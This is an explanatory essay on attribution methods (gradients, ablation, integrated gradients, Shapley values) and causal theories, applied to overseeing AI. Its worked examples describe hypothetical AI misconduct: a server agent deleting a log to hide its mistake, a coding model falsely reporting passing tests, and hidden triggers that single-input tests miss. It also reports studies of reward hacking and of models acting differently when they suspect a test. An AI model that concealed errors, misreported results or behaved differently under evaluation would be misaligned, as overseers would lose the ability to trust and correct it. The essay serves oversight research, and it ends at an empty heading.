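# What Would Change a Model's Output and What Produced It: Two Kinds of Explanation and Their Use in Overseeing AI

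## What would change an output, and what produced it

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or text, into an output by running numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. Anyone with access to the network can read those numbers, but reading them does not show why the input led to that output. Over the last decade, researchers in explainable AI and interpretability have built dozens of methods for explaining single outputs. Some measure how the output would change if something in the input or inside the network were different. Others divide the actual output among the things that produced it.

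The difference matters to an overseer, meaning a person or system that must decide whether to trust a model's behaviour. Suppose an AI agent that maintains a company's servers deletes a log file that recorded a mistake the agent had made an hour before. The overseer can ask what would have changed this one suspicious output and what produced it. The agent might have kept the file if the disk had been emptier, or if the log had not recorded the mistake. As for what produced the deletion, the agent may have been freeing disk space, hiding its mistake, or both.

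The factors that produced an output are usually also the ones that would change it, since an event usually would not have happened without the things that brought it about. But the two explanations can differ so much that the most important factor in one is the least important in the other. Two very small models are enough to show this, once a few terms are defined.

### Scores, baselines and units

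An attribution is a score for how much one input feature (such as a pixel or a word) or one internal component (such as a neuron) matters to one output. Attribution methods differ in how they define "matters".

Sensitivity explanations describe how the output would change if a feature, component or circumstance were different. Gradients, ablation and activation patching all provide explanations of this kind. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes as one feature moves slightly from its present value while everything else stays fixed. In ablation, the overseer removes a component or input feature by setting it to zero or to an average, then reruns the network to see what changes. In activation patching, the overseer replaces a component's activity with the activity it has on another input. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) gives the example of a language model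 that has read "The manager" and should continue with "is". A researcher copies one component's activity from a run on "The managers" and measures how far the model's preference moves towards "are".

A contribution explanation divides an output among the things that produced it, measuring from a baseline of one or more reference inputs. A feature's contribution is its share of the gap between the actual output and the output at the baseline. A method satisfies completeness if these shares add up to exactly that gap. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) suggests a black picture as the baseline for image networks and a vector of zeros for text. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) tells users to choose a baseline by asking what they want to measure differences against. It uses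 an all-zero image for handwritten digits but shuffled or average sequences for DNA.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that no attribution method is free of assumptions. Every method requires choosing what it means for a feature to be absent, what to compare the input with, or which nearby inputs count. They also distinguish attribution from a feature's causal effect, which is how the prediction would change if someone altered that feature. An attribution equals this effect only under further assumptions, which its users seldom state.

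The papers use these same words with other meanings. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan use "Sensitivity" for an axiom about which features must get a nonzero score. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, use it for how much the explanation itself changes when the input changes slightly. The climate scientists Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, use "attribution" only for contributions.

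Mamalakis and colleagues show that the two kinds of score are different by comparing their units. A gradient is measured in units of output per unit of input, while a contribution is measured in units of output. If a network predicts rainfall in millimetres from temperature in degrees, the gradient is in millimetres per degree and the contribution of temperature is in millimetres. Ranking features by gradient is like ranking shops by their prices, while ranking them by contribution is like ranking shops by how much you spent there.

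*Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) makes the same point with an investment example. Suppose capital in ten years is C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts put into two investments. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into x₂. If the investor put $100,000 into x₁ and $1,000 into x₂, the final capital is $115,000. Measured from a baseline of investing nothing, x₁ contributed $105,000 of that and x₂ contributed $10,000. Ranking the investments by contribution therefore gives the opposite order from ranking them by gradient, and both rankings are correct.

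Mamalakis and colleagues give a second reversal, F = sin(X₁) + cos(X₂) at the point (0, 0), where the output is 1. The slope is 1 in X₁ and 0 in X₂, yet X₂ accounts for the whole output because the sine term is 0 and the cosine term is 1. This split holds if both terms are zero at the baseline, as they are at (0, π/2). If the baseline is (0, 0), it is the same as the input, so both contributions are 0.

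Ablation doesn't fit neatly into the division by units. Its result is the difference between two outputs, so it has the same units as a contribution. It is still a sensitivity explanation, because it shows how the output would change if a feature were removed, and the effects of removing features one at a time need not add up to the output.

### Two models small enough to work by hand

Model A, f(a, b) = min(1, a + b), adds its two inputs and caps the sum at 1. Both inputs are 1, and both are 0 in the baseline.

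If a model outputs min(1, a + b) and both inputs are 1, the sum is 2 and the output is capped at 1. A small change to either input leaves the sum above 1 and the output unchanged, so the gradient with respect to each input is 0. Ablating either input by setting it to 0 also leaves the output at 1, because the other input is still 1. An overseer who relied on these tests would conclude that neither input mattered, although the two inputs are the only reason the output is 1 rather than 0.

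The contributions come out differently. The output at the baseline is 0, so completeness requires the two shares to add up to 1, and since a and b play interchangeable roles, a method that treats interchangeable inputs alike must give each of them 1/2. One can also get there by raising both inputs together from 0 to 1. The output climbs until each input reaches 1/2, where the sum hits the cap, and is flat from then on. Each input accounts for half of the climb. (This is the calculation behind a method by the name of integrated gradients; Shapley values, which average over the orders in which one could add the inputs, also come to 1/2.)

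Shrikumar and colleagues used a small network with this behaviour to motivate DeepLIFT, their contribution method. They describe the inputs as having saturated their contribution to the output.

The 1/2 depends on the order in which we raise a and b and on the baseline. If we raise a all the way before raising b, a is credited with the whole 1 and b with 0, and completeness still holds. If the baseline is a = 0, b = 1, the output there is already 1, so a contributes 0.

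Model A can represent an agent that has two motives for deleting the file, either of which is enough on its own. Here a is the aim of freeing disk space and b is the aim of hiding the mistake. If only b is removed, the agent still deletes the file, and the same is true if only a is removed. An overseer who tests one motive at a time will therefore conclude that the agent acted neither to hide the mistake nor to free disk space. Removing both at once would expose the error, because the output then falls to 0. But the overseer has to think of testing that pair, and a network with n components has 2ⁿ sets of components to try. Mueller notes that testing every combination is infeasible and suggests a step-by-step search over sets as a compromise.

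Contribution scores also leave out information here, because they are 1/2 and 1/2 for both the capped sum and the product a·b. With the product, neither input is enough alone. The gradient with respect to each is 1, and removing either takes the output from 1 to 0. An overseer who sees only the contributions therefore knows that both motives contributed to the deletion, but not whether the agent would have deleted the file without one of them.

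Model B is g(u) = 10u, with u at 0 and a baseline of 0. The output and the baseline output are both 0, so u contributes 0. The gradient is 10.

Suppose u is a trigger, some phrase or circumstance that would make the agent misbehave, and it is absent from the present input. Its contribution of 0 is correct, since the trigger played no part in this output. But if u had been 1, the output would have been 10, and an overseer who looked only at contributions would have no warning of this. Ablation gives no warning either, because setting u to 0 changes nothing when u is already 0. Mueller recommends that researchers also inject high activity into inactive components, which would find the trigger in Model B immediately.

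The gradient finds the trigger in Model B only because the trigger acts gradually. If the output were instead 0 for u below 1/2 and 10 otherwise, the function would be flat at u = 0, so the gradient would be 0 and would miss the trigger too. A trigger in text might well behave more like this, since a phrase is either in the prompt or it isn't. Setting u to 1 would reveal the trigger in this version, but that requires some idea of what to try. Given that idea, a contribution method would also work. With a baseline of u = 1, where the trigger is present, the gap to divide is 0 − 10, and the trigger's absence receives a contribution of −10.

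| | Model A, either input | Model B, u | Model B with a step, u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the present input | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Change in output when this input alone goes to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Change in output when this input alone goes to 1 | 0 (it is already at 1) | +10 | +10 |
| Contribution, baseline 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

The two kinds of score differ in both models, but for different reasons. Model B is linear, like the investments, and in a linear model each kind of score can be converted into the other. Multiplying the slope by the input's distance from the baseline gives the contribution, here 10 × 0 = 0, so an overseer needs only the slope and the input. In Model A the same multiplication gives 0 × 1 = 0, but the contribution is 1/2, and no rule can recover it from the slope at this one point. Ancona and colleagues prove a related general result. They compared five methods, including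 integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and removing one feature at a time, and asked when the scores of any set of features add up to the effect of removing that set. This holds for sets of every size at once only if the model is linear or behaves linearly on the task, in which case all five methods agree.

Contribution explanations, like sensitivity explanations, can be read as predictions about hypothetical changes. Yeh and colleagues score an explanation by choosing a class of changes to the input, using the explanation to predict how far each change would move the output, and averaging the squared error. They then find which explanation has the smallest error for each class. For tiny changes to one feature, it is the gradient, and for removing one feature, it is the measured effect of that removal. For moving the entire input to the baseline at once, it is any explanation with completeness,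 and for removing random sets of features with certain weights, it is the Shapley values. In Model A, the scores of 1/2 and 1/2 exactly predict the effect of setting both inputs to 0 together, but they are off by 1/2 when a alone is set to 0.

Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Some of this disagreement must come from differences in baselines and other settings, so the figure does not measure how often the two questions have opposite answers. It does suggest that milder versions of the disagreement seen in Models A and B are common.

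### Dependence and production

Philosophers argued over cases like Model A for decades before researchers began ablating neurons. The idea behind ablation goes back to David Hume, who wrote in the eighteenth century that when one object causes another, "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed." David Lewis's *Causation* (1973) developed this idea into a detailed theory. An event e depends causally on an event c if, had c not occurred, e would not have occurred. To decide what would have happened, one considers the possible situations without c that are most like the actual one.

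Lewis distinguished causation from dependence because an effect need not depend on its cause. In cases of preemption, one cause produces the effect while a backup stands ready that would have produced it otherwise, so the effect depends on neither. Lewis therefore allowed causation through chains of dependence: if e depends on an intermediate event d, and d depends on c, then c is a cause of e, even if e would have happened without c. No such chain runs from the backup to the effect.

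Model A is different because neither input is the backup. Philosophers call this symmetrical overdetermination, where two causes are present, each is enough for the same effect, and both have an equal claim to it. Lewis set such cases aside in a footnote because he had no "firm naive opinions" about them and so could not use them to test a theory. That was reasonable in 1973, but it leaves a gap for anyone who builds on his work, and Mueller argues that interpretability research takes Lewis's kind of theory for granted. Mueller also notes that as of 2024 nobody had shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, though preemption had been found, and that when several components have the same effect, each will usually add something to its size. The exact zeros of Model A are therefore an idealisation. A more realistic worry is that a second cause adds only a little to the effect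 of the first, so its measured effect falls below the researcher's threshold.

The philosopher Ned Hall, in *Two Concepts of Causation* (2004), concluded that the trouble came from looking for one causal relation when there are two. Dependence, which is Lewis's relation, holds when e would not have occurred without c. Production is the relation we mean when we say that c helped to generate e or bring it about.

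In Hall's best-known example, two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy throws a split second earlier, and her rock shatters it. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered it instead, so the shattering does not depend on her throw. It also does not depend on any later point in her rock's flight, so Lewis's chains of dependence cannot connect her throw to the shattering. Everyone still agrees that Suzy's throw broke the bottle. Hall calls this production without dependence, and Model A is another case of it.

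He also describes the converse, dependence without production. Suzy is now a bomber pilot, and Billy, flying escort hundreds of miles away, shoots down an enemy who would otherwise have shot her down. Without Billy's shot there would have been no bombing, so the bombing depends on it. But nothing passes from the shot to the bombs, and Suzy never knows it happened. Hall also holds that an event can depend on an absence, even though an absence cannot produce anything. This fairly describes Model B, where the harmless output depends on the trigger being absent, but that absence contributes nothing to the output.

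Hall thought that dependence and production serve different purposes. Decisions call for dependence. If you only want your team to win, and it will certainly win with you on the bench and probably lose with you on the field, you should stay on the bench, even though you could help produce a victory only by playing. Explanation uses both relations, since one can ask what brought an event about or why it happened even though something was set to prevent it. Hall allowed production to matter in decisions only when a person cares about it for its own sake, as a player does who wants to have helped win. An overseer also cares about production in this way if they would treat the agent differently if concealment had any part in the deletion.

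Not everyone accepts that there are two relations. In *Causal Reality*, the philosopher Michael Strevens grants that many have sided with Hall, but proposes a single underlying causal reality that we talk about at two levels. Kistler's *Metaphysics of Causation* (2025) surveys six families of theory and finds that none fully reduces causation to something else, though several distinguish useful notions. An overseer can leave the dispute open, because the two questions have different answers in Models A and B whichever side is right.

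Hall's production corresponds only loosely to a contribution score, because a contribution is always relative to a baseline and Suzy's throw broke the bottle regardless of any baseline. Hall also admits that judgments about production can change with the level of description. He imagines a unit that fires only when two others, c and d, both send it a signal. At that level, both help to produce its firing. But a more detailed description of the unit may show that c's signal alone drives the firing and d only blocks something that would have blocked c, so d no longer counts as producing it. A neural network can be described by layers, by neurons or by patterns across many neurons, so an overseer who asks what produced an output may get different answers at each level.

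### Four views of what an overseer needs

There are four main views on which kind of explanation would help an overseer detect deception or goal-directed behaviour. Some hold that the overseer needs to know what would change the output, because the danger lies in what the model will do on inputs nobody has tried. Others want to know what produced the output, because a motive to deceive matters even if an innocent motive would have led to the same act. Defenders of a single causal test argue that suitable interventions on one causal model of the network can answer both questions, so the overseer need not choose between them. Sceptics hold that neither answer identifies deception, because an overseer could know which features or components mattered and still not know what the model was trying to do.

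## The case for asking what would change the output

An overseer who learns that the agent deleted the log file will mostly want to know what it will do next. The agent may soon run with logging switched off, or on servers that hold customers' money instead of test data. Neither condition held when it deleted the file, so even with a complete account of what produced the deletion, the overseer would still have to work out how the agent behaves under those conditions. Sensitivity explanations address such questions about changed circumstances.

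OpenAI has tried to forecast behaviour in this way on a large scale. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They counted how often the replies misbehaved and compared the counts with real traffic after the release. For types of forbidden content whose real rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, the method predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. Predictions based on OpenAI's usual test prompts, which had provoked misbehaviour in the past, were right 54% of the time. The method's worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for a form of cheating known as calculator hacking. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attributed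 most of that error to differences between the simulated conditions and the real ones.

Overseers often can't run a model in the conditions that worry them. If they could, they would hardly need an explanation. The UK's AI Security Institute tests whether models would misbehave in high-stakes work. Its *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that models probably don't do such work yet, so a model given the task could reasonably suspect a test. If it acts on that suspicion, the test no longer predicts how the model will behave in real use. Overseers can't simply correct for this, because the effect can differ between models. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments by Abdelnabi and Salem in which shifting models' awareness of being tested changed safety-relevant behaviour in different directions. Overseers therefore have to use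 the changes they can test to predict how the model would behave in conditions they can't reproduce.

### From small changes to large ones

Gradients measure the effect of very small changes to an input. A saliency map colours each pixel or word by a score, and in gradient saliency the score is the size of the gradient. This takes little compute, since one backward pass through the network scores every feature. For text, the features are embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words inside the network. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues, 2022) describes gradient methods as measuring how far one must move in embedding space to change the output. But a small step from one word's embedding rarely lands on another word's, so the gradient usually describes a change that no edit to the text could make. It also misses effects that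 appear only after a larger change, such as those of Model A's capped inputs or a trigger with a sharp threshold.

People misread the maps as well. Schuff and colleagues showed 50 crowdworkers sentences with coloured words and asked how important a given word was to the model. The workers tended to rate short words as less important, even though the colours already showed how important each word was. Using bar charts instead of colours removed this effect.

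Removing a feature tests a larger change. It is a but-for test, which checks whether the output would have been the same without the feature. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model that outputs 1 if 0.4x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.1x₃ is at least 0.5, and 0 otherwise. With all three features at 1, the sum is 0.6. Removing x₁ leaves 0.2, and the output falls to 0. Removing both x₂ and x₃ leaves 0.4, and the output also falls to 0. But removing only x₂ or only x₃ leaves 0.5 and the output stays at 1, so neither seems to matter when features are tested one at a time.

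A nearest counterfactual example is the input most like the actual one that gets a different output. For a model that has rated a patient as high risk, it might be the same patient with a blood pressure of 110. Because a search for such an example can change several features at once, it can find combinations that removing one feature at a time would miss. In the three-feature model, however, the nearest example changes only x₁, and the overseer finds the pair x₂ and x₃ only by asking for several different examples.

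For text, the overseer can have the language model write the example itself. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), the model labels a text, edits it as little as possible to flip the label, and then labels the edited version. The last step is essential because the edit may not flip the label. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found that leading models could almost always flip the label, but with far larger edits than necessary. When asked for minimal edits, they usually changed too little to flip it.

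Even a correct nearest example may involve the wrong change. A slightly emptier disk might have stopped the deletion, for instance, but we would learn little from that about what happens with logging turned off, a much bigger change.

An overseer can choose how to edit a prompt and make the edit as large as they like. Language model outputs are partly random, so *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns against treating a single run as definitive. The overseer has to sample many responses to both the original and edited prompts, then compare how often the behaviour occurs.

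Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, used this method on a mistake by Google's model Gemma-3-27B. Asked to explain a script, Gemma misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. The function's parameters were named "max" and "min", but "max" wasn't the maximum. With "max" at 10 and "min" at 2, the function returns values from 2 to 11, while Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. Renaming the parameters "a" and "b" cut the errors to 1 in 30. The arithmetic was the same in both versions, so the names had misled the model.

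Each prompt has to be run repeatedly because the output can vary between runs. If the true error rate is 26 in 30, two runs of the same unedited prompt will disagree 23% of the time, and an overseer who compared single runs could mistake that disagreement for the effect of an edit. Thirty runs are still too few to detect rare behaviour. If an agent misbehaves once in a thousand runs, there is a 97% chance that 30 runs will include no misbehaviour.

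An edit can also change more than the overseer intended. Karvonen and colleagues filter out edits that alter several things at once. They also drop behaviour that shifts with any rewording, such as the name of a story's protagonist changing from Sarah to Anna.

Other edits change less than intended. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models told that the stakes were real still put the probability that they were being tested at 15% to 55%. Agents are also harder to test this way, because each run depends on its own sequence of decisions and observations. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) concludes that clean counterfactuals are rarely possible in realistic agent runs. If an edited prompt leads the server agent to open a different file first, everything after that may differ too.

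### Goals as a readiness to adapt

Forecasting is one reason to ask what would change a model's output. Another is the argument that having a goal is a matter of what one would do if things were different.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy, or rule for choosing actions, if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent by this definition. It is perfect for reducing the flow of water, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues use this example to argue against a definition by Orseau and colleagues, which depends on how well an objective summarises what a system actually does. The rock might pass for an agent by that measure. A system can look goal-directed by accident in one set of conditions, and only its behaviour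 in other conditions will show whether it is.

Their main example is a mouse on the middle of three squares, which can head left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it was heading with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Heading right therefore finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and heading left with probability 0.3. If the probability that the cheese is on the right changes to 0.1 and the mouse learns this, the two probabilities of finding the cheese swap, and a mouse that is after the cheese will switch to heading left.

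The same kind of experiment distinguishes ends from means. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse will stop adapting to changes in the ice, because it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese.

A thermostat isn't an agent under this definition, because it would go on working the same way if the heater began to cool the room. A policy learned by trial and reward generally isn't an agent either, because it is frozen once training ends. Kenton and colleagues attribute the agency to the training process, which would have produced a different policy in a different world. Language models are also frozen after training, but they can adapt to information in their prompts. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) argues on that basis that it is reasonable to ascribe intentions to GPT-4.

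Ward and colleagues say that an agent intends an outcome if some other action would be just as good for the agent, provided that action also guaranteed the outcome. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intended to get the money, because he would no longer want to start the fire if the money were coming anyway. He didn't intend to destroy the car, since he would still want to start the fire even if the car were going to burn anyway.

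Formally, let π be the agent's policy, π̂ an alternative and Y a set of outcomes. The agent intends the outcomes in Y if

expected utility under π ≤ expected utility under π̂, with Y held at the values it has under π,

and no smaller set will do. (The full definition also picks out the circumstances in which the agent intends each outcome.)

The rule about smaller sets lets the definition handle overdetermined motives. Suppose the server agent gains 3 from freeing disk space and 3 from hiding its mistake, and loses 1 by deleting a file. Deleting the log brings 3 + 3 − 1 = 5. Keeping the log brings 3 if the disk space will be freed anyway, 3 if the mistake will stay hidden anyway, and 6 if both are guaranteed. Keeping the log is at least as good as deleting it only when both are guaranteed, so the agent intended both outcomes. Testing one motive at a time would have missed this, as it did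 in Model A. However, Ward and colleagues concede that checking every set is infeasible in practice.

Nobody can read an agent's utilities directly off its behaviour, but researchers can make an outcome certain and see whether the agent acts differently. In the video game CoinRun, researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin always lay at the far right, so running to the end and going for the coin looked the same. When they put the coin directly in front of the agent, it still ran to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not enough of a reason on its own for its behaviour. A second agent, trained with coins in many places, did change course for the coin.

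Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural test agrees with their definition if the agent chooses the best policy under every change and switches only when it gains by switching. These are strong assumptions to make about a language model.

### If approval were certain

Deception can be defined in the same terms. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) restates an earlier definition by Ward and others, in which one agent deceives another about a claim if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other falsely believes the claim, and the deceiver does not believe it. Belief is also defined by behaviour. An agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed that the claim was true, and would have acted differently had it observed that the claim was false. Apollo Research's *Understanding strategic deception and deceptive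 alignment* adapts this work to language models, defining strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve some outcome.

Suppose a coding model runs its tests, the tests fail, and the model reports that they passed. A reviewer approves the code. Let approval be worth 2 to the model and an accurate report worth 1. The false report brings 2, while the truth would have led to rejection and brought 1. If approval were certain, the truth would bring 3 and the false report still only 2, so the model would report the failure. It therefore lied to win approval. (Sahbane and colleagues use the same payoffs in a war game, where a weak army that would rather retreat stands its ground so as to look strong.)

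The other two conditions also hold. The reviewer acted as though the tests had passed and would have rejected the code if shown the failure, so the reviewer had a false belief. The model would have reported a pass whatever the result, so it doesn't count as believing that the tests passed.

A model that had made an honest mistake in reading the test log would behave differently. Making approval certain would not change its report, but showing it the failure unmistakably would.

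The overseer could promise approval in the prompt, whatever the tests show, then compare the rate of false reports with and without that promise. A sentence that mentions the review but leaves approval uncertain would help as a control, by showing whether the coding model reacts to the mere mention of review. Ward and colleagues used a similar control when they gave GPT-4 the goal of making a user say "banana". GPT-4 stopped hinting when the user said "banana" but carried on when the user said "apple", so it wasn't reacting to the mere mention of a fruit.

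Controls don't remove every doubt. GPT-4 also translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken at face value, the definition implies that GPT-4 had translated the text so that the user would learn to make C-4. GPT-4 probably refused because the added sentence named the explosive, which led it to recognise the instructions or give more weight to avoiding harm. A promise of approval might likewise make the coding model more honest by making it suspect a test. And if the false reports continue, the model may have a second motive, or may not believe the promise.

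### Whether this describes the act or only a disposition

Many of an overseer's decisions depend on what the model is disposed to do. For example, whether to let the model merge code unsupervised depends on how accurate its future reports are likely to be. These tests can inform such decisions even if they seem to show only the model's disposition, and the overseer has just one false report to judge.

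One can also ask what would have changed the output in a single episode. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) aims to estimate what an agent would have reported to the user under the same conditions if the prompt had been different. Ordinary resampling lets those conditions vary from run to run, so it gives a rate over many possible episodes.

Ward's definition of intention is also tied more closely to the act than the word "disposition" suggests. Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision was an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world, meaning that the decision brought about that particular event. In their example, a recommender system shows addictive videos to keep a user watching, but the user falls asleep with the app running. The system gets the viewing time it aimed for but didn't intentionally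 cause it, because the videos made no difference. The definition therefore isn't purely about dependence, since the agent must have brought the outcome about, according to its own model, as well as wanted it.

This definition also has the familiar problem with backups. The proof relies on a but-for test, which requires that some other decision would have prevented the outcome. Suppose Suzy throws a rock at a bottle, knowing that Billy's rock will break it if hers doesn't. The bottle breaks whatever she does, so by this definition she doesn't intentionally break it, even though her rock is the one that hits it. Similarly, if two agents each falsify a record, each knowing that the other would have done it anyway, neither counts as falsifying it intentionally. Defining the outcome as the bottle breaking *from Suzy's rock* could avoid this, but the verdict would then depend on how finely the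 overseer describes the outcome.

### Judging explanations by prediction

If an overseer's job is to predict what a model will do, a good explanation is one that improves those predictions. Counterfactual simulatability measures how well an explanation lets an observer predict the model's behaviour on altered inputs. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader will infer that the model would also answer "yes" for penguins. If it answers "no", the explanation has misled the reader about the model, even though "no" is correct.

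Chen and colleagues score explanations on precision, the share of inferences people draw from an explanation that match the model's real answers, and on generality, the variety of questions it applies to. They found that precision did not correlate with how plausible people found an explanation, so an overseer can't rely on plausibility to identify precise explanations.

For the server agent, the explanation "it deletes the log if the disk is full or the log records a mistake" does well by this standard because it lets an observer predict what the agent will do in all four combinations of those conditions. Giving each reason a contribution of 1/2 does less well, because the same numbers would fit an agent that deletes the log only when both conditions hold.

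Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, applied the idea to 18 models' explanations of their own answers. Other models predicted each model's answers to altered questions, with and without the explanation. The score is

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without),

so a rise from 70% to 80% counts as a third of the possible gain. The models scored between 11% and 37%. But 5% to 15% of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car drive on into four men rather than swerve into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. With the sexes swapped, it swerved into the men. Nothing in the first answer would have shown that the stated principle was not the one at work.

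Such scores depend on the choice of altered inputs. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found that the benefit of the same explanations varied with how they altered the questions. The benefit was also about twice as large for a weaker AI judge as for a stronger one. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained models to write reasoning that helps with these predictions. Prediction accuracy rose by 35 points when the change removed a planted hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion, but by only 2 points for more general changes.

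Mayne and colleagues take their altered inputs from real records that differ in at most two features. They argue that changing one concept at a time misses interactions, and that artificial edits can produce nonsense, such as medically impossible patients. This makes sense for testing a diagnosis, but an overseer who worries about what a model would do with logging off has no such records, and success on similar cases is weak evidence about very different ones.

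Counterfactual simulatability favours explanations of what would change the output, because an explanation scores well only if it helps predict what the model would do with altered inputs. If two agents would behave alike under every possible change, the same explanation would score equally well for both, even if different internal processes led them to delete the log. Defenders of sensitivity can accept this, because two such agents have the same intentions by the behavioural test of intention.

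## The case for asking what produced the output

Suppose two server agents both delete the log whenever the disk is full or the log records a mistake. One agent reads the log first and, if it finds a mistake, deletes the log without checking the disk. The other checks the disk first and, if it is full, deletes the log without reading it. When both conditions hold, the first agent is hiding a mistake and the second is freeing space. But both agents delete the log in exactly the same circumstances, so changing the circumstances can't reveal which one was hiding a mistake.

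We usually think this kind of difference matters in people. A bank clerk who moves a customer's money to cover up a theft has done wrong, even if the bank had already planned the same transfer. An overseer who learns that an agent was hiding a mistake will also want to check the rest of its work from that day.

Defenders of sensitivity explanations can correctly reply that the second agent is just as dangerous, since it too would hide a mistake if the disk had room. A contribution explanation of the second agent's run would not reveal this. But the first agent searched for mistakes during its run, so an explanation of that run can include the search. A sensitivity test would detect it only if the overseer thought to empty the disk.

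Completeness can also reveal that an explanation is missing something. Suppose the agent's preference for deleting the log is 10 points higher than at the baseline, and the overseer finds that disk space contributed 4 points and the file's age 1. The other 5 points must have come from something the overseer hasn't identified. Separate sensitivity tests can't reveal this gap, because their effects need not add up to the total difference. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) states that completeness gives meaning to the size and sign of each score.

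A complete account can still mislead. If it omits two causes that contribute +5 and −5, they cancel and leave no gap to reveal the omission. Completeness also does not guarantee that the shares are right, since shares of 1 and 0 satisfied it in Model A too.

### From slopes to shares

The simplest contribution method, gradient times input, multiplies each input's slope by its distance from the baseline. This worked for linear models but gave both of Model A's inputs a contribution of 0.

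In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) show how far other methods can depart from gradient times distance from the baseline. They consider methods that satisfy completeness, give 0 to features the model ignores, and, when two models are added together, add their scores. They prove that for smooth models, any such method yields gradient times distance from the baseline plus a remainder. Under a further continuity condition, the model's curvature limits the size of that remainder. A linear model has no curvature, so its remainder is zero. Model A bends abruptly where its sum reaches the cap, and there the remainder can be the entire score.

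Integrated gradients deals with the bend by measuring the slope all the way from the baseline to the input. For an input x and a baseline x′, feature i receives

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

Here α is the fraction of the way from the baseline to the input. The user moves all the features together in a straight line, averages the slope for feature i along the way, and multiplies this average by the distance feature i moved. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan found that 20 to 300 gradient calculations were enough in practice.

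In Model A, with both inputs at 1 and a baseline of 0, each input's slope is 1 until α reaches 1/2 and 0 after that. The average slope is 1/2, so each input contributes 1/2, as before.

Suppose the log records a far more serious mistake, so that b is 3 while a is still 1. The sum at fraction α is 4α, which reaches the cap when α is 1/4. The average slope for each input is therefore 1/4, and the contributions are 1 × 1/4 = 1/4 for a and 3 × 1/4 = 3/4 for b.

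Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the winnings of a team among its players. Let v(S) be the model's output when only the features in the set S are present. With n features, feature i receives

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The second bracket is the amount that i adds when it joins S. The first is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before i, so the formula averages what i adds over every order.

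Model A's two inputs can be added in only two orders. If a comes first, it raises the output from 0 to 1, and if it comes second, it adds nothing, so its Shapley value is 1/2. The Shapley value of b is also 1/2. Both values stay the same when b is 3, because either input alone still reaches the cap, whereas integrated gradients gave b three times as much credit as a. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan describe a similar disagreement over the function min(x₁, x₂) at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, where integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁ and Shapley values split it equally. They call the choice between the methods "somewhat subjective".

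Exact Shapley values also take a lot of computation to calculate. Twenty features form about a million sets, so users of larger models have to estimate the values from a sample. They must also decide what it means for a feature to be absent. Sarpong and Commey distinguish replacing the absent features with reference values from averaging over the values they usually take alongside the features that are present. The two choices give the same values in general only if the features are independent. With the second, the log's size could be given credit for a deletion even if the agent never looked at it, because large logs tend to occur on full disks.

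### What the baseline decides

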